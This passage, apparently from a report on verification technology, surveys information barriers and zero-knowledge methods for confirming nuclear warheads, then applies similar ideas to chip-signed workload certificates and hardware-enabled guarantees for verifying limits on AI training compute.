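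*Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a joint paper by Sandia and Russia's weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, treats this as the central difficulty. It calls any flaw that stays dormant during tests a hidden switch. With full documentation, examiners can find such a switch in software by reading every instruction, but documentation doesn't help with hardware, because it doesn't show the actual silicon structures inside a chip, and nobody could quickly confirm it if it did. At worst, any chip might contain a "shadow processor" that waits for a signal and then alters the result.

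The Russian engineers proposed keeping the trigger signal out with a shielded case, fitted with sensors that would reset the machine and erase its data if anything unusual entered. They also wanted to buy parts on the open market from different makers, write all the software themselves without an operating system, and use circuit boards with only two layers, so that inspectors could see every connection without X-rays. For these reasons they rejected ready-made computer boards like those in TRIS. Their design makes a hidden switch harder to trigger, but as with the AVNG, the gamma rays themselves might trigger it.

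In TRIS, the software check could not reach data held on one programmable chip, and the unit that sorted the detector's pulses sat outside the sealed can. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) describes a successor, NG-TRIS, that moved the unit inside the can and read out the chip's contents so that the hash covered them.

They also looked for a faster way to examine the can. The original method, which looks for disturbances in electric currents in the steel, took about 20 minutes. Taking heat images after a flash of light took seconds, but it missed the smallest of the holes that the engineers had drilled and repaired as a test. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, describe a further version that puts the red and black computers in separate cases and arranges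 the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

### Duplicates, joint design and a computer from the 1980s

Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories built an attribute system, NG-AMS, from ordinary commercial parts. They bought the parts "blind", so that sellers would not know their purpose, and chose among them at random. If a host supplied ten machines and rigged one, inspectors would have a nine in ten chance of picking a clean machine for the measurement, and they could take the rest apart. As with the copies considered for the Trilateral Initiative, random choice doesn't help against a flaw that every machine shares, but blind buying should make such a flaw less likely. The weakness of NG-AMS was its complexity, since it ran Windows XP, which no inspector could check line by line.

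From 2007, in the UK–Norway Initiative, a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons worked together to design an information barrier that a working paper published by the United Nations (2010) describes as robust, simple and fairly cheap. The partners also rehearsed inspections with their roles reversed. During a visit to Norway in December 2008, Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector from a state without nuclear weapons. The exercises used a mock bomb called Odin, with cobalt-60 and sodium-22 in place of plutonium.

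The Initiative produced two working prototypes. The first could detect cobalt-60, and the second was designed to measure the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which makes it an attribute system. The partners published most of the software and circuit plans. Göttsche and Kirchner call the plutonium test results rather satisfactory, with some bias. The project showed that two such states can design a barrier together without either having to disclose secrets. But its processor was a modern commercial chip, and publishing the software could not show whether the chip itself contained anything hidden.

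Researchers at Princeton looked for a processor that both sides could trust. Their first Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), built in 2015, followed the general concept of TRIS on a cheap off-the-shelf board. Its software was open, but its processor and circuit plans were proprietary. The second version, IBX II, uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Kütt and Glaser's comparison shows that its processor is very different from those in earlier systems.

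| System | Main processor | Clock speed | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| NG-TRIS | AMD 586 | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in |

The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. Kütt and Glaser see reason to trust it because it has so little spare capacity that hiding a second function would be extremely difficult, and because its makers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet thought of. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit, so an inspector could compare a chip with their record.

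IBX II merges the gamma spectrum into 12 bins and calculates χ² = Σ (M − T)²/T, where M is the item's count in a bin and T is the template's. It collects 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate the researchers expect in an inspection. Its spectra were essentially identical to those of a modern detector, and it could detect subtle differences between sources. The published comparison used small laboratory sources of sodium-22 and caesium-137, so it shows that an old computer can do the calculation but not that the system can identify a warhead.

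The argument from age also has limits. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to establish that a particular chip is an old one or an exact copy. The cards that connect the detector also include a commercial chip that converts the detector's signals into numbers, and a rigged one could falsify the data before it reached the 6502.

Sandia has since tried having each side supply part of the equipment. Polack and colleagues propose simple modules that pass data in only one direction, so that a compromised processor at the end can't influence the measurement at the start. If the host and the inspector supplied alternate modules, each would control the inputs and outputs of the other's modules. In 2020 the design had no prototypes. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (2024), Brotz, Polack and colleagues have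 the host supply the red computer and the inspector supply its program, while each side brings its own black computer. The inspector would still have to trust the host's hardware to run the program as written.

None of these systems has entered service. Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that about thirty years of work had produced no viable, widely accepted barrier. Yan and Glaser regard hidden functions and leaks as serious obstacles and recommend that states develop common standards, a shared test object and a barrier that both sides can authenticate. Chinese weapons scientists have relevant experience because they completed a barrier system for six plutonium attributes in 2011.

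Hamel suggests a way to reduce how much the host must trust the electronics. The host would place radioactive sources and a closed box of absorbing material beside the warhead, so that TRIS recorded only a mixed spectrum. The same sources and box would be present at every later measurement, so real warheads would still match. The inspector would check with a Geiger counter that the added sources were not strong enough to drown out the warhead. The host would have to keep the sources secret, because anyone who measured them alone could subtract their spectrum from the mixture. The sources would also decay, so a genuine warhead might fail if too much time passed between recording the template and the inspection. Hamel leaves it to later work to establish whether the matching would still be reliable.

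## Zero-knowledge comparison of nuclear warheads

An information barrier records a secret measurement and must then protect it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to compare warheads without recording the secret. The prover loads the detectors beforehand so that every genuine warhead leaves them with the same flat reading.

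The Princeton group also wanted detectors without electronics. In a 2014 paper for the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, the group noted that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. At the time, nobody could reliably detect such a change.

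### Readings that always add up to the same number

The group explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and claims that both hold the same number of marbles, which she wants to keep secret. If each cup holds 37, she secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup is poured into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. If the cups had held 12 marbles each, Alice would have put 88 in each bucket and Bob would still have counted 100, so he learns only that the cups match.

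If the cups hold 37 and 30, Alice can prepare buckets of 63 and 70 and hope that Bob pairs them so that both totals are 100. If he pairs them the other way, he counts 107 and 93, and Alice is caught.

In the warhead version, neutrons take the place of marbles:

1. The two sides agree on a number, N_max, which is the count each detector would reach with nothing between it and the neutron source.
2. With the verifier out of the room, the prover takes neutron images of its own warheads. For each detector position it subtracts the count behind the warhead from N_max. The result is the complement of the image.
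3. The prover exposes fresh detectors to just enough neutrons to record the complement. It prepares one preloaded set for the reference warhead and one for the item under inspection.
4. The verifier chooses which set goes with which object.
5. A neutron beam passes through each object into its detectors and adds to the preload.
6. Both sides count. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector should show N_max, give or take random scatter.

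Suppose N_max is 1,000. A detector behind a thick part of the warhead might receive 400 counts, so its preload is 600. One behind a thin part might receive 800, so its preload is 200. Both end at 1,000, and the final counts show no image of the warhead.

The method needs a detector that can carry a count from one exposure to the next. The group chose bubble detectors, which are glass tubes of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can make a droplet expand into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. Later neutrons add more bubbles, and nobody can tell by counting which ones came from the preload. High pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the tubes can be reused.

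An earlier version, described in the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, hid the image in random numbers. The prover starts two detector arrays at identical random values between 0 and 7. Each detector returns to 0 after 7, so one that starts at 5 and receives a signal worth 4 ends at 1. Each array looks random by itself, and only the difference between them shows whether the objects match. The detector for this scheme was hypothetical, whereas bubble detectors already existed.

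### The odds of passing a fake

A prover with a fake warhead has two ways to preload the detectors. It can prepare both sets for the reference warhead, but then the fake will always be detected. It does better to prepare one set for the reference and one for the fake. The verifier can't tell the sets apart and assigns them at random, so there is a 1/2 chance that each warhead gets the set prepared for it and both images are flat.

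The prover must bring new preloads for the next round, and the verifier chooses again. As with Ann and Ben's coloured balls, the fake's chance of passing halves with every round, so it passes n rounds with probability 1/2^n, or about 3.1 per cent for five. This is consistent with the slides *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), which give 95 per cent confidence after the fifth round.

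This calculation assumes that the measurement always detects a mismatched pair, but a real measurement can miss one. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, write β for the chance that a mismatched pair passes. With one reference and one inspected item, the fake then survives a round with probability at most 1/2 + β/2. If β is 0.1, this bound is 0.55, and the maximum chance of surviving five rounds rises from about 3 to 5 per cent.

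Larger batches reduce the prover's chance of cheating successfully. Suppose the prover presents the reference together with nine fakes, and brings one preload for the reference and nine for the fakes. The reference gets its own preload with probability 1/10. Otherwise the mismatch goes unnoticed with probability β = 0.1, so the chance of escape is at most 1/10 + 9/10 × 0.1, or 0.19. Over three such rounds it falls below 1 per cent. The prover has the same chance with a single fake in the batch, and a lower one with between two and eight. With five fakes among ten objects, only one pairing in 252 would give every object a matching preload.

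More rounds also raise the chance that an honest prover fails one. If a genuine warhead fails 5 per cent of tests through random scatter, it has a 23 per cent chance of failing at least one of five tests. The verifier can then test the item again, and the accidental failure does not harm the prover, because the counts are still random numbers around N_max. Philippe and colleagues left for later work the question of which test schedule reaches a given level of confidence with the least effort.

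### Why the scatter must be flat too

Neutrons arrive at random, so repeated counts differ. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the typical scatter is the square root of the average. A detector that averages 400 counts usually gives a count within about 20 of that average, and one that averages 800 usually gives a count within about 28.

The scatter in the final counts would give the secret away if the preloads were exact. In the example above, one detector starts with 600 bubbles and the other with 200, and both average 1,000 at the end, but the first would scatter by 20 and the second by 28. A verifier who saw enough measurements could work out from the scatter that each measurement added about 400 bubbles to the first detector and 800 to the second, and so recover the image of the warhead.

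The prover avoids this by making the preload random in the same way, exposing the detector to a dose that produces 600 bubbles on average, with a natural scatter of about 24. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total at every position has an average of 1,000 and a scatter of about 32. The verifier could have produced such numbers alone with a random number generator, which satisfies the formal test of zero knowledge.

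The prover's measuring errors can also leak information. Suppose it takes only one image of the reference warhead and by chance records 420 where the true average is 400. It will then aim for 580 in every preload, and the totals at that position will average 980 instead of 1,000. A single inspection would not show this, but the average over hundreds of genuine warheads would. The size of such errors depends on the secret count, so the prover has to average many images before it prepares any preloads.

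### Simulated tungsten and real metal cubes

The evidence in 2014 came from simulations. Glaser and Goldston's slides show results for an unclassified test object with tungsten rings, exposed to simulated neutrons of 14 million electronvolts (MeV). With N_max at 5,000, a genuine object produced an even field of random specks. When the researchers replaced the tungsten rings with lead, a clear pattern appeared. They also simulated removing 543 grams of tungsten, about 7 per cent of the total, from one segment of the outer ring.

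Detecting a small change takes far more neutrons than detecting a large one. The Princeton group's calculations for the INMM workshop found that about 1,000 counts per detector could expose a large substitution, while a 95 per cent chance of detecting the replacement of 7 per cent of the tungsten with lead might take 32,000. Random variation is about 3 per cent of the count at 1,000 and 0.6 per cent at 32,000, so a small difference stands out only at the higher figure. The group calls its numbers conservative because they leave out additional detectors to the side of the object.

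Two years later Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on real objects at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in a pattern, hid them under an aluminium hood, and placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind them. Each exposure lasted about four minutes. They repeated every scenario ten times and added the counts, which brought N_max to 1,191 bubbles.

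The table gives the result for each object as a P value, the probability that a genuine item would produce counts at least as uneven as those observed.

| Object under the hood | P value |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube added | Below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10^-16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

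The first three fakes were unmistakable. Whether the last one, the aluminium cube, is caught depends on the P value below which the two sides agree to reject an item. At 0.05 the cube fails, but so does one genuine item in twenty. At 0.01 the cube passes. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences of this size.

The experiment is better evidence for the physics than for the whole protocol. The matching object left a flat reading with the predicted scatter, so the complement works outside a simulation. However, the researchers used only one orientation and one neutron energy, and they tested every fake against a preload made for the reference. They did not test the case that matters most for the odds of catching a cheating prover, where the prover brings a preload that matches its fake. The objects also contained no uranium or plutonium.

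Measurement time could also be a problem. At about 120 bubbles in four minutes, the same apparatus would need about 18 hours to collect the 32,000 counts needed according to the simulations, for just one object in one orientation. A stronger source or more sensitive detectors would shorten this.

### Telling one isotope from another

Fast neutrons interact in nearly the same way with most heavy isotopes. An image made with 14 MeV neutrons might therefore not reveal that a prover had replaced a weapons-grade plutonium pit with one of reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to obtain (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*).

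The Princeton group proposed two additional measurements to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium. Reactor-grade plutonium spontaneously emits more neutrons, so detectors at the side of the object could register the difference with the beam turned off. The second measurement uses a beam of much slower neutrons, which split plutonium-239 more readily than the other isotopes. In a simulation by Glaser and Goldston, this method could distinguish an eight-centimetre plutonium sphere with 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 from one with 81.2 per cent. The 2016 experiment didn't include either measurement.

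A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a method that compares the warheads' isotopes instead. The nuclei of each isotope absorb photons at specific energies and then emit photons again, a process called nuclear resonance fluorescence. The prover sends a beam of high-energy X-rays through the warhead, whose isotopes absorb some of the photons at those energies. The remaining photons strike a foil made of the same isotopes in amounts that only the prover knows. Shielded detectors record the photons that the foil sends back. The more plutonium-239 the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's signal at the plutonium-239 energies.

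The foil encrypts the measurement. A warhead that lets through half of the resonant photons, measured with a foil that returns one in a thousand of them to the detectors, gives the same reading as a warhead that lets through a quarter, measured with a foil that returns two in a thousand. The verifier can use the same foil to compare another warhead with the reference warhead, but can't work out from the reading how much plutonium either contains.

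Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, combined this with measurements from several directions, so that a fake would have to match in shape as well as material. In simulations of a Soviet warhead, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a set of standard fakes more than 99.9 per cent of the time, according to MIT News. Replacing the weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 was much easier to detect than replacing it with a lower grade of plutonium. Slides by Danagoulian list a discrepancy of 107 sigma for the first and 14.6 sigma for the second.

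The first laboratory test followed a year later. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) used plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of the same weight per unit area, a swap that an ordinary X-ray image would probably have missed. To compare an object with the reference, they added up the strengths of six uranium-238 peaks for each and divided the difference between the two sums by its uncertainty.

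The three fakes in which lead replaced all of the uranium differed from their references by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 sigma. A fake in which lead replaced half of the uranium differed by 4.6 sigma. The genuine object, measured again the next day, differed by 1.7 sigma, mainly because the beam had changed. With an alarm at 3 sigma, the test classifies all five cases correctly. Vavrek and colleagues mention 5 sigma as a suitable threshold for a treaty meant to produce few false alarms, but the half-lead fake would have passed at that threshold.

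Each object took about an hour to measure, but the objects were thin. Real warheads may put 3 to 18 times as much material in the beam, and plutonium-239 and uranium-235 give weaker signals than uranium-238. By the researchers' figures, the MIT apparatus would need more than a year to detect a lead substitute in the thickest plutonium model. A dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times as strong and ten times as many detectors, would need about five hours for the same case and 15 to 20 minutes for a thick uranium weapon.

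The MIT design also discloses more than the Princeton one. The verifier sees the whole spectrum, and since uranium-238 has several peaks, it might write an equation for each peak and solve for the warhead's thickness. The prover can prevent this by placing extra plates of unknown thickness in the beam. The verifier could then learn at most an upper limit on the combined thickness of the warhead and plates. Vavrek and colleagues don't claim that the method is zero-knowledge, and they consider a full study of what the rest of the spectrum reveals a vital next step.

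Slow neutrons offer a simpler way to recognise isotopes. Heavy nuclei absorb neutrons at particular energies of a few electronvolts, and a neutron's energy is easy to measure from its travel time, because slower neutrons arrive later. The neutrons travelled 15 metres in the experiment reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019), which takes about 150 microseconds at 50 electronvolts and about 1,060 microseconds at 1 electronvolt. The prover again hides the result with a filter of secret composition.

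The experiment used a cylinder of 90 per cent molybdenum and 10 per cent tungsten, by length, in place of a plutonium pit. Molybdenum represented plutonium-239 and tungsten represented plutonium-240. Cylinders with 50 and 90 per cent tungsten failed immediately. A square block with the same thickness of each metal along the beam passed when it faced the beam directly (P = 0.42), but failed when turned by 45 or 90 degrees. Genuine copies passed at all three angles. Each measurement took about five minutes. The prover uses a different filter for each angle so that the verifier can't learn about the shape by comparing measurements.

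A hollow sphere would be harder to check than a block because it looks the same from every side. Engel and Danagoulian note that hollow spheres of the same thickness but different radii would pass if the operators always turned them about their centres, so they must also shift the object at random with each rotation. Explosives are a bigger practical obstacle, since about 6.5 centimetres of explosive cuts the beam of slow neutrons a thousandfold. The prover therefore has to dismantle the warhead first and present only the pit.

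Hecla and Danagoulian had earlier simulated a version closer to the Princeton method, with a secret mask shaped so that pit and mask together have the same thickness everywhere. The combined image was statistically the same as a flat plate's. Engel and Danagoulian dropped the image and the complicated mask to simplify the measurement, and they acknowledge that their method falls short of zero knowledge. In their simulations with a filter of 1.8 kilograms of plutonium, the verifier could infer only that the pit's mass was between zero and a figure well above what a bomb needs.

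### Two warheads and one rotating mask

Sandia National Laboratories developed a different system, CONFIDANTE (CONfirmation using a Fast-neutron Imaging Detector with Anti-image Null-positive Time Encoding). It needs no beam because it uses the neutrons that plutonium emits by itself. Marleau and Brubaker's *An Implementation of Zero Knowledge Confirmation using a Two-dimensional Time-Encoded Imaging System* describes the basic arrangement, in which a cylindrical mask with a pattern of thick and thin areas rotates around a detector.

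The operators put the reference on one side and the inspected item on the other. Each half of the mask is the inverse of the opposite half, so whenever the mask blocks neutrons from one object, it lets through the matching neutrons from the other. Suppose the detector receives 70 neutrons a second from the reference and 30 from an identical item. A moment later it may receive 40 and 60, but the total is still 100. If the inspected item emits only half as many neutrons as the reference, the totals are 85 and 70, and the count rises and falls as the mask turns.

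The inverse half of the mask replaces the Princeton preload, so the prover has no secret detectors to prepare or protect. The total count still depends on how strongly the objects emit neutrons, so a verifier who could read it would learn something about them. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) therefore check whether counts go above a maximum or below a minimum. They demonstrated a correct match and a correct rejection, and present the work as a step towards meeting the acceptance requirements of nuclear facilities. They claim to protect geometrical information specifically.

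Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Sandia had not shown that CONFIDANTE could catch a fake in which a neutron source of similar shape and strength replaced the warhead's plutonium.

| Method | Radiation | Sensitivity to isotopes | What the verifier sees | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Fast neutrons from a generator | Weak without extra measurements | Bubble counts around N_max | Steel and aluminium cubes |
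| MIT, photons | High-energy X-rays | Strong | A spectrum altered by a secret foil | Uranium plates and lead |
| MIT, slow neutrons | Neutrons of 1 to 200 electronvolts | Strong, but only for bare pits | A spectrum altered by a secret filter | Molybdenum and tungsten |
| CONFIDANTE | Neutrons from the plutonium itself | Depends on neutron output | Whether the count stays within limits | A matching and a non-matching case |

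### Objections to the Princeton protocol

Sandia and Los Alamos specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control examined the protocol in a tabletop exercise on 3 September 2014 (Marleau, Brubaker et al., 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). They were most impressed by the verifier's last-minute choice, which works with any kind of detector and gives the verifier some say in a measurement that the prover otherwise controls. The same reasoning applies to a data centre's hashed traffic records, where the prover must commit before it knows which records the verifier will pick.

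They were less convinced by the name and saw the scheme as a kind of template matching, with the added burden that the trusted reference warhead itself has to be present at each inspection.

Most of the panel's other concerns were about leaks. The zero-knowledge property holds only if the measurement is done correctly, and a mistake can expose part of the preload. If the prover forgets to turn on the beam, the verifier sees the entire complement and can reconstruct the image. Smaller errors reveal less per measurement. With a beam 5 per cent too strong, the detector with a preload of 600 ends at 1,020 and the one with 200 ends at 1,040. At 1 per cent, the totals are 1,004 and 1,008. One measurement would not show that difference against a scatter of 32, but the average of a thousand measurements could. A small misalignment would similarly reveal the edges of the warhead's parts.

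Philippe and colleagues propose that both sides monitor the beam with their own instruments, which should catch large errors in the dose. The Sandia panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the verifier sees the counts but not which position each came from. This would hide the object's shape, though the panel was unsure whether an unusual spread in the counts might be sensitive.

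Glaser and Goldston proposed letting the prover check the detectors before the verifier does. Someone photographs the detectors and leaves the film undeveloped. The prover then examines the detectors in private and releases them if they show nothing unexpected. The verifier reads them and checks them against the photographs, which act as a physical commitment. This protects an honest prover from an accident, but it also lets a dishonest one hold back an incriminating result. The panel warned that the verifier's choice loses much of its value if the prover can withhold measurements. A treaty would have to state whether refusing to release the detectors counts as a failure.

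Because a failed comparison leaks information, the equipment is also hard to test. The panel thought that the verifier would want to see a false object fail, as with any template system, but testing a false object against a real preload reveals part of the preload. A rehearsal with harmless objects, like the open mode of the plutonium machines, would show that the detectors work but not whether the secret preloads were prepared honestly.

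The prover also needs to keep the preloaded tubes covered until the exposure ends, and the verifier needs to know that the tubes are ordinary ones. Philippe and colleagues would let the verifier pick the tubes for the inspection from a larger collection and take the rest home to check. Afterwards, the two sides would use pressure to clear the bubbles from some of the used tubes and expose them again. The verifier may count the bubbles, but the proof covers only those counts, so the prover needs to keep the verifier from measuring anything else the exposure leaves behind, such as radioactivity that the neutrons have produced in the tubes.

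Engel and Danagoulian propose checking their electronic detector with duplicates, as earlier designers proposed for information barriers. But in their scheme the verifier would supply the copies and the prover would take all but two apart. If two of ten copies had hidden functions, the chance that the prover would leave exactly those two intact would be 1 in 45.

Inspection time limits how many times a measurement can be repeated. The panel expected each measurement to take from tens of minutes to several hours, and doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few tens per warhead. Cryptographers can quickly repeat a digital proof until the chance of error is negligible, but a treaty might have to accept a chance of a few per cent. That may be low enough to deter a state that would face serious consequences if caught.

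The panel also noticed that secrecy conflicts with persuasion when more than two states are involved. A record of a zero-knowledge exchange doesn't convince an outsider, because the two participants could have made it up. In arms control, both sides may want to show other governments that an inspection was genuine, but those governments would need observers in the room or some other reason to believe that the prover and the verifier weren't colluding.

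No treaty has used any of these methods. Engel and Danagoulian wrote in 2019 that no treaty requiring verified warhead dismantlement had been enacted, and in 2025 Sweany and colleagues still described warhead confirmation as a task for future agreements. Vavrek and colleagues think nuclear weapons laboratories would first have to assess the methods, since university researchers can't test them on weapon materials in realistic, classified shapes.

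## Signed records from the AI chips themselves

The zero-knowledge methods for warheads try to keep secrets out of electronics, which is impossible for a training run because its code, data and weights exist only in chips and on the cables between them. Several researchers therefore want the chips to record what they run. In workload attestation, a chip signs a statement about which program it ran on which data. Under the example agreement, the verifier could receive a signed statement that a run took fewer than 10^26 operations without seeing the weights.

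AI chips already have some of the necessary parts. Chip makers developed confidential computing so that cloud customers could process private data on rented computers without the owners of those computers being able to read it. It closes off part of a machine, called an enclave, from everyone outside, including the machine's owner.

### From a built-in key to a signed report

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, trace an enclave's security to secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses for its certificates, someone else can forge signatures that pass the same check.

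Secure boot controls what the chip runs when it starts. The chip loads its lowest-level software, the firmware, only if an approved party, normally the manufacturer, has signed it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see this requirement as an advantage of firmware over ordinary software, which a machine's owner can easily replace. Some chips also block a return to older firmware versions.

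Secure boot limits which software can start, and measurement keeps a record of what started. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, so the firmware hashes the operating system, which hashes the application. This produces a chain of hashes covering every layer.

A matching hash shows only that the software is a particular file. To know what the file does, the verifier has to read the source code and know that it compiles to that file. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file, and so the same hash.

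The enclave also encrypts its memory, using a key that it creates each time it starts and destroys when it stops. Someone who reads the memory chips directly gets only scrambled data.

Finally, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number, the chain of hashes and a temporary public key. The random number proves that the report is new. The temporary key lets the verifier open an encrypted connection that ends inside that particular enclave. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the hashes, and sends its own data only if all of them are correct.

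Trask and colleagues illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, names the owner of the larger one and deletes everything else. One starts the program in an enclave, and both check the signed report before sending their balances. The enclave acts as an information barrier, and checking the hash replaces inspecting the machine's software line by line.

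### A certificate for a run below the threshold

Baker and colleagues apply this to treaties with "hardware-backed workload certificates", records that the prover's chips would sign to show how they produced a model, an output or a test result. A limited version already exists as open-source software, but the version a treaty would need is still an outline. Petrie and Aarne name Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies working on credible records of how a model was trained.

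Suppose a state trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 20 days, with the chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. The run takes about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, so the state does not have to notify its rival. The steps below combine Baker and colleagues' outline with a counting method from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

1. Every chip starts under secure boot with system software that both sides have approved. The chips check one another's signed reports before they exchange data, so the prover can't add a chip that keeps no record.
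2. The prover loads its training code and declares that the job is training. It also declares which parts of memory will hold the weights and which will hold the training data.
3. The system software hashes the code and data, and tests the declaration against what the chips are doing. For example, chips in a training run regularly pool their results to update the weights, so memory declared as weights should take part in this exchange.
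4. Each chip counts its operations. Whenever it passes on an intermediate result, it attaches a signed receipt for the work behind that result.
5. The devices add up the receipts, going back to the random numbers from which training started. Here, 100,000 chips have each done about 6.9 × 10^20 operations.
6. One device compares the total with 10^26 and signs a statement that the weights with a certain hash took fewer operations than that.

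The verifier checks the signature and learns that the run was under the limit, but the statement does not reveal the total, the code or the data.

The sum in step 5 must avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose device A does 5 units of work and sends the result to devices B and C, which add 2 and 3 units. If a fourth device combines their results and adds their totals of 7 and 8, it gets 15, although only 10 units of work were done. The receipts therefore have to record where each contribution came from.

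Undercounting is a more serious problem. A prover could train a model elsewhere and bring its weights into the monitored cluster disguised as training data, so the certificate would cover only the final part of the training. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem but think it is probably solvable. Baker and colleagues want the system software to analyse data moving inside the cluster as well as data entering and leaving it, because weights can be hidden in harmless-looking files.

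The state could also show the verifier an accurate certificate while hiding a later one. If it continued the run for another ten days, the total would reach about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, but it could show the certificate from day 20 and delete the one from day 30. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip count its certificates in storage that the prover can't reset. If the count is 412 and the prover hands over 411, one is missing.

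As another safeguard, the verifier can compare the certificates with the chip-hours available. The certificate from day 20 accounts for only 48 million of the 72 million chip-hours that 100,000 chips provide in 30 days. This check works only if the verifier knows the number of chips, which the certificate alone does not reveal.

The approved software must also run the whole time, not just when the verifier checks. Baker and colleagues suggest, among other measures, a firmware update that removes the option to turn off secure boot, and a counter in the chip that advances whenever the chip runs without the approved software.

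### Six layers of verification

Certificates belong to the first of six layers that Baker and colleagues propose for checking an AI agreement.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records signed by the chips that do the work | The verifier may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
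| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, together with re-running parts of the work | Several technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

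The first layer gives the most direct evidence because a chip handles the actual code and data, which a power meter or an interview can reveal only indirectly.

Like the other techniques, certificates can't reveal a hidden data centre, so Baker and colleagues consider chips that slow down unless the verifier regularly confirms that their certificates are in order. A hidden site full of such chips would soon be useless. But the verifying state could also cripple its rival's legitimate data centres by withholding confirmations. In a milder version, the prover would issue the confirmations itself, and the verifier could see them but not block them. Either way, inspectors would have to find older chips that lack this feature and factories that could make more of them.

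### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In a three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose adding a small second processor to each AI chip or group of chips. They call the design flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The second processor, the "guarantee processor", would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and read everything that passes in or out. A sealed enclosure would protect both the chip and the processor.

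The separate guarantee processor is meant to be easier to trust than the AI chip. Anyone could examine its design, and it could be far simpler, which is much the same reason warhead researchers turned to a 1980s home computer. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor would read the data directly, so the verifier would not have to trust the inner workings of the AI chip at all.

Receipts would become less detailed at each stage. The first might record that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result. The next would contain only the sum, X + Y + Z, and the last would record only that the sum is less than a limit L. The first two can stay on the devices, so only the last has to leave the data centre.

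This works for a limit on operations because a machine can check whether the limit was met. It doesn't work for a rule that models must be "safe", which nobody can yet define precisely enough for a chip to check. For such a rule, Petrie and colleagues would instead let the verifier's representative read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. They suggest an AI agent might eventually do the reading.

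Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that visibly shows tampering is enough for verification, since inspectors can check a sample of devices. If the devices also enforce a rule, they have to erase their keys or disable the AI chip as soon as someone breaks in. The detector that triggers this would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that no one could set it off remotely.

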